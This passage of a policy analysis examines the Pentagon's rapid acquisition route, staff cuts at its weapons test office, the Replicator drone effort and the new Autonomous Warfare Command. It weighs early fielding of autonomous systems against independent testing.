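Programmes on the Pentagon's rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition, are supposed to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the route with immature technologies. Seven of eight such programmes still on the route had technologies that remained immature. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technologies, went into full production within five years.

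GAO sees growing evidence that the rapid route is not delivering usable weapons faster. This weakens the argument that testing is the main obstacle, because a programme whose technology doesn't work yet will be late with or without testing. For example, the Army's Autonomous Navigation System never reached operational testing, so operational testing could not have delayed it.

However, the Air Force's control system for GPS satellites also supports the case for trying systems out earlier. The service spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it before its acquisition chief recommended cancellation in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme's list of problems was growing because it was not acting on users' feedback. In a separate report in December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that programmes involve testers in planning how to buy a weapon. The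 Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and disagreed with one.

### The test office after the cuts

Congress created the test office in 1983 after embarrassing failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. The office approves test plans, monitors how the services carry them out, and reports to Congress.

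In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Some posts later returned, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
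| **Whole office, including other posts** | **126** | **30** | **45** |

Staffing has recovered mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare, the part most likely to oversee a ground robot, still has only about a quarter of its old posts. The Pentagon also closed the directorate for emerging technologies, which had sponsored work on testing autonomous and continuously changing systems, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023).

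In January 2025, before the cuts, the office reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and electronic warfare (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). After the cuts, the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their own fields, and pointed to gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. This gap is especially serious for robots because jamming is one of the conditions most likely to cut a machine off from its operator.

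The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts don't explain the whole fall. But as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the rapid route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

The office also lost almost all of its senior civilian posts. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A junior tester may find the same fault as a senior one but have more trouble persuading a general to delay a programme over it.

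In his memo, Hegseth said the reorganisation would save an estimated $300 million a year and make the armed forces more lethal and efficient. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it also warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". According to Scanlon, GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Weaker oversight would also make such cases harder to find, so the lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring.

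Weapons did poorly in the office's latest results. In fiscal 2025 it judged four of 11 operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It found only three of 13 suitable for use, compared with 48%. Problems with reliability, availability, safety and training were the main reasons for the unsuitable ratings. The office judged too few weapons to show a clear decline. Even if each weapon had the usual 53% chance of being judged effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one year in five. The cuts also came too late to have caused most of the weapons' faults.

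The office considered the testing itself fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Reasons for the shortfalls included services putting weapons into use before operational testing, differences between the tested version and the one the troops received, and too little data to analyse.

The DOT&E report calls for ranges for testing autonomy where several uncrewed machines can operate together safely, with radio spectrum set aside and instruments to record what happens. It also calls for simulated ranges that can test a robot's actual hardware and software, and for more staff who can analyse AI data. DOT&E plans to study where the recent cuts across the Pentagon's test workforce have left gaps, though it would have been better to do that study before the cuts.

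### What did Replicator show?

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy drones faster was Replicator. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, largely to counter China's advantage in numbers. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. It saved years of design work by mostly choosing machines that companies had already developed, including the Switchblade 600 and the Altius 600.

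According to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds of Replicator systems instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline. It did not publish a full count. It later handed the work to a new group under Special Operations Command, and a second phase of Replicator focused on defence against small drones.

Replicator missed its target, but it still delivered hundreds of drones in two years, which is fast compared with programmes that take 12. Its delivery figures are less useful as evidence of reliability, because they don't show how often the drones lost their links, attacked the wrong thing or needed a second operator. A fast programme could publish these rates for its first units. Without them, planners of the next programme would learn mainly about faster contracting.

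### A drone manager and a new command

On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon put all its uncrewed and autonomous systems under a single portfolio manager who reports directly to the deputy defence secretary (Seapower Magazine, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). The post covers both offensive and defensive systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026) and takes authority away from the individual services (Scanlon, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, 2026).

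A single manager could help testing by requiring every drone company to record failures in the same way, so that the Army could learn of a fault in a naval drone's radio if its own drones use the same one. But a manager whose job is to deliver large numbers of drones quickly also has a reason to shorten tests, and fewer independent testers are left to object. The June memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, adds to the pressure for speed.

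The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is supposed to bring buying and fighting even closer together. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. On 30 November the team's leaders set several target dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Target date | Step |
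|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers, including over buying |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new command of this kind needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass any in time, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers.

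The careers in robotics may improve oversight more than the command itself. Robot operators who stay for ten years, unlike the Army's Patriot crews, could learn to recognise their machines' mistakes. But none of the steps in Vincent's article concerns testing. The command will need its own testers or a clear agreement with the services' testers, ideally before it starts buying.

### Field early or test first?

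Hegseth defends faster buying by arguing that it is better to take risks in acquisition than in war, and the Air Force defends its drone wingmen the same way. An army that waits for a perfect drone may have to fight without any. Vincent reports that, when announcing the new command, Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was to build a system that can adapt rather than to find one winning drone.

Early fielding can also find faults sooner because it produces so many trials. In a month of 10,000 missions, like the one Ukraine's ground robots had in April, a fault that occurs once in 2,000 missions would appear about five times. Testers who ran ten trials a day would wait 200 days on average to see it once. Soldiers also use machines against a real enemy and in ways that testers don't think of.

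Combat use reveals a fault only if somebody notices and records it. An operator knows when a supply robot stops in a field. But if an armed drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, the operator may record a successful attack, because the drone is gone and nobody from the unit visits the site. Combat use therefore reveals mechanical faults much more reliably than errors in identifying people, which matter most for human oversight.

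Independent testers can set up a mission in which they know who everyone is. They also have less reason than the manufacturer or the programme office to overlook a bad result. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that programme managers and builders may not tell the department whether the testing was done properly.

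Supporters of faster buying can reply that independent tests often come too late, when a design is already expensive to change. That is a good argument for bringing testers in earlier, but a weaker one for having fewer of them, because following several versions of a robot through development takes more work than running one large trial at the end.

Some testing could also be quicker without becoming less independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when nobody is aboard. This makes sense on an empty range, where testers could run far more trials if they didn't treat every robot like a crewed aircraft. The argument is weaker when support crews are nearby, because they can still be put at risk, as when a captain was thrown into the water during the Navy's drone boat tests.

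The right balance between speed and testing depends on what a failure would do. An army can reasonably give soldiers unarmed supply robots after a few dozen trials and learn from the robots it loses. A robot that picks out people as possible targets needs independent trials before anyone relies on it to help decide whom to shoot. The army could still send early versions to the front with their guns locked, to scout, collect data and show where the software goes wrong.

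Better records would help settle the wider argument over early fielding and independent checks. They would strengthen the case for early fielding if they showed that programmes that fielded early found and fixed serious faults sooner than similar programmes that tested first, without more deaths from friendly fire or mistaken attacks. Independent checks would be easier to justify if outside testers regularly found serious faults that companies and programme offices had missed, or if weapons without such checks failed more often in service.

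The Pentagon could look for this evidence among its roughly 110 rapid programmes, of which the test office oversees 15. But the office probably chooses the largest or riskiest programmes, which might fail more often anyway, so simply comparing those 15 with the rest would mislead. It would be fairer to take 20 similar drone projects and choose ten at random for full independent testing. All 20 would log their failures the same way, and investigators would check a sample of the attacks that units had recorded as successes.
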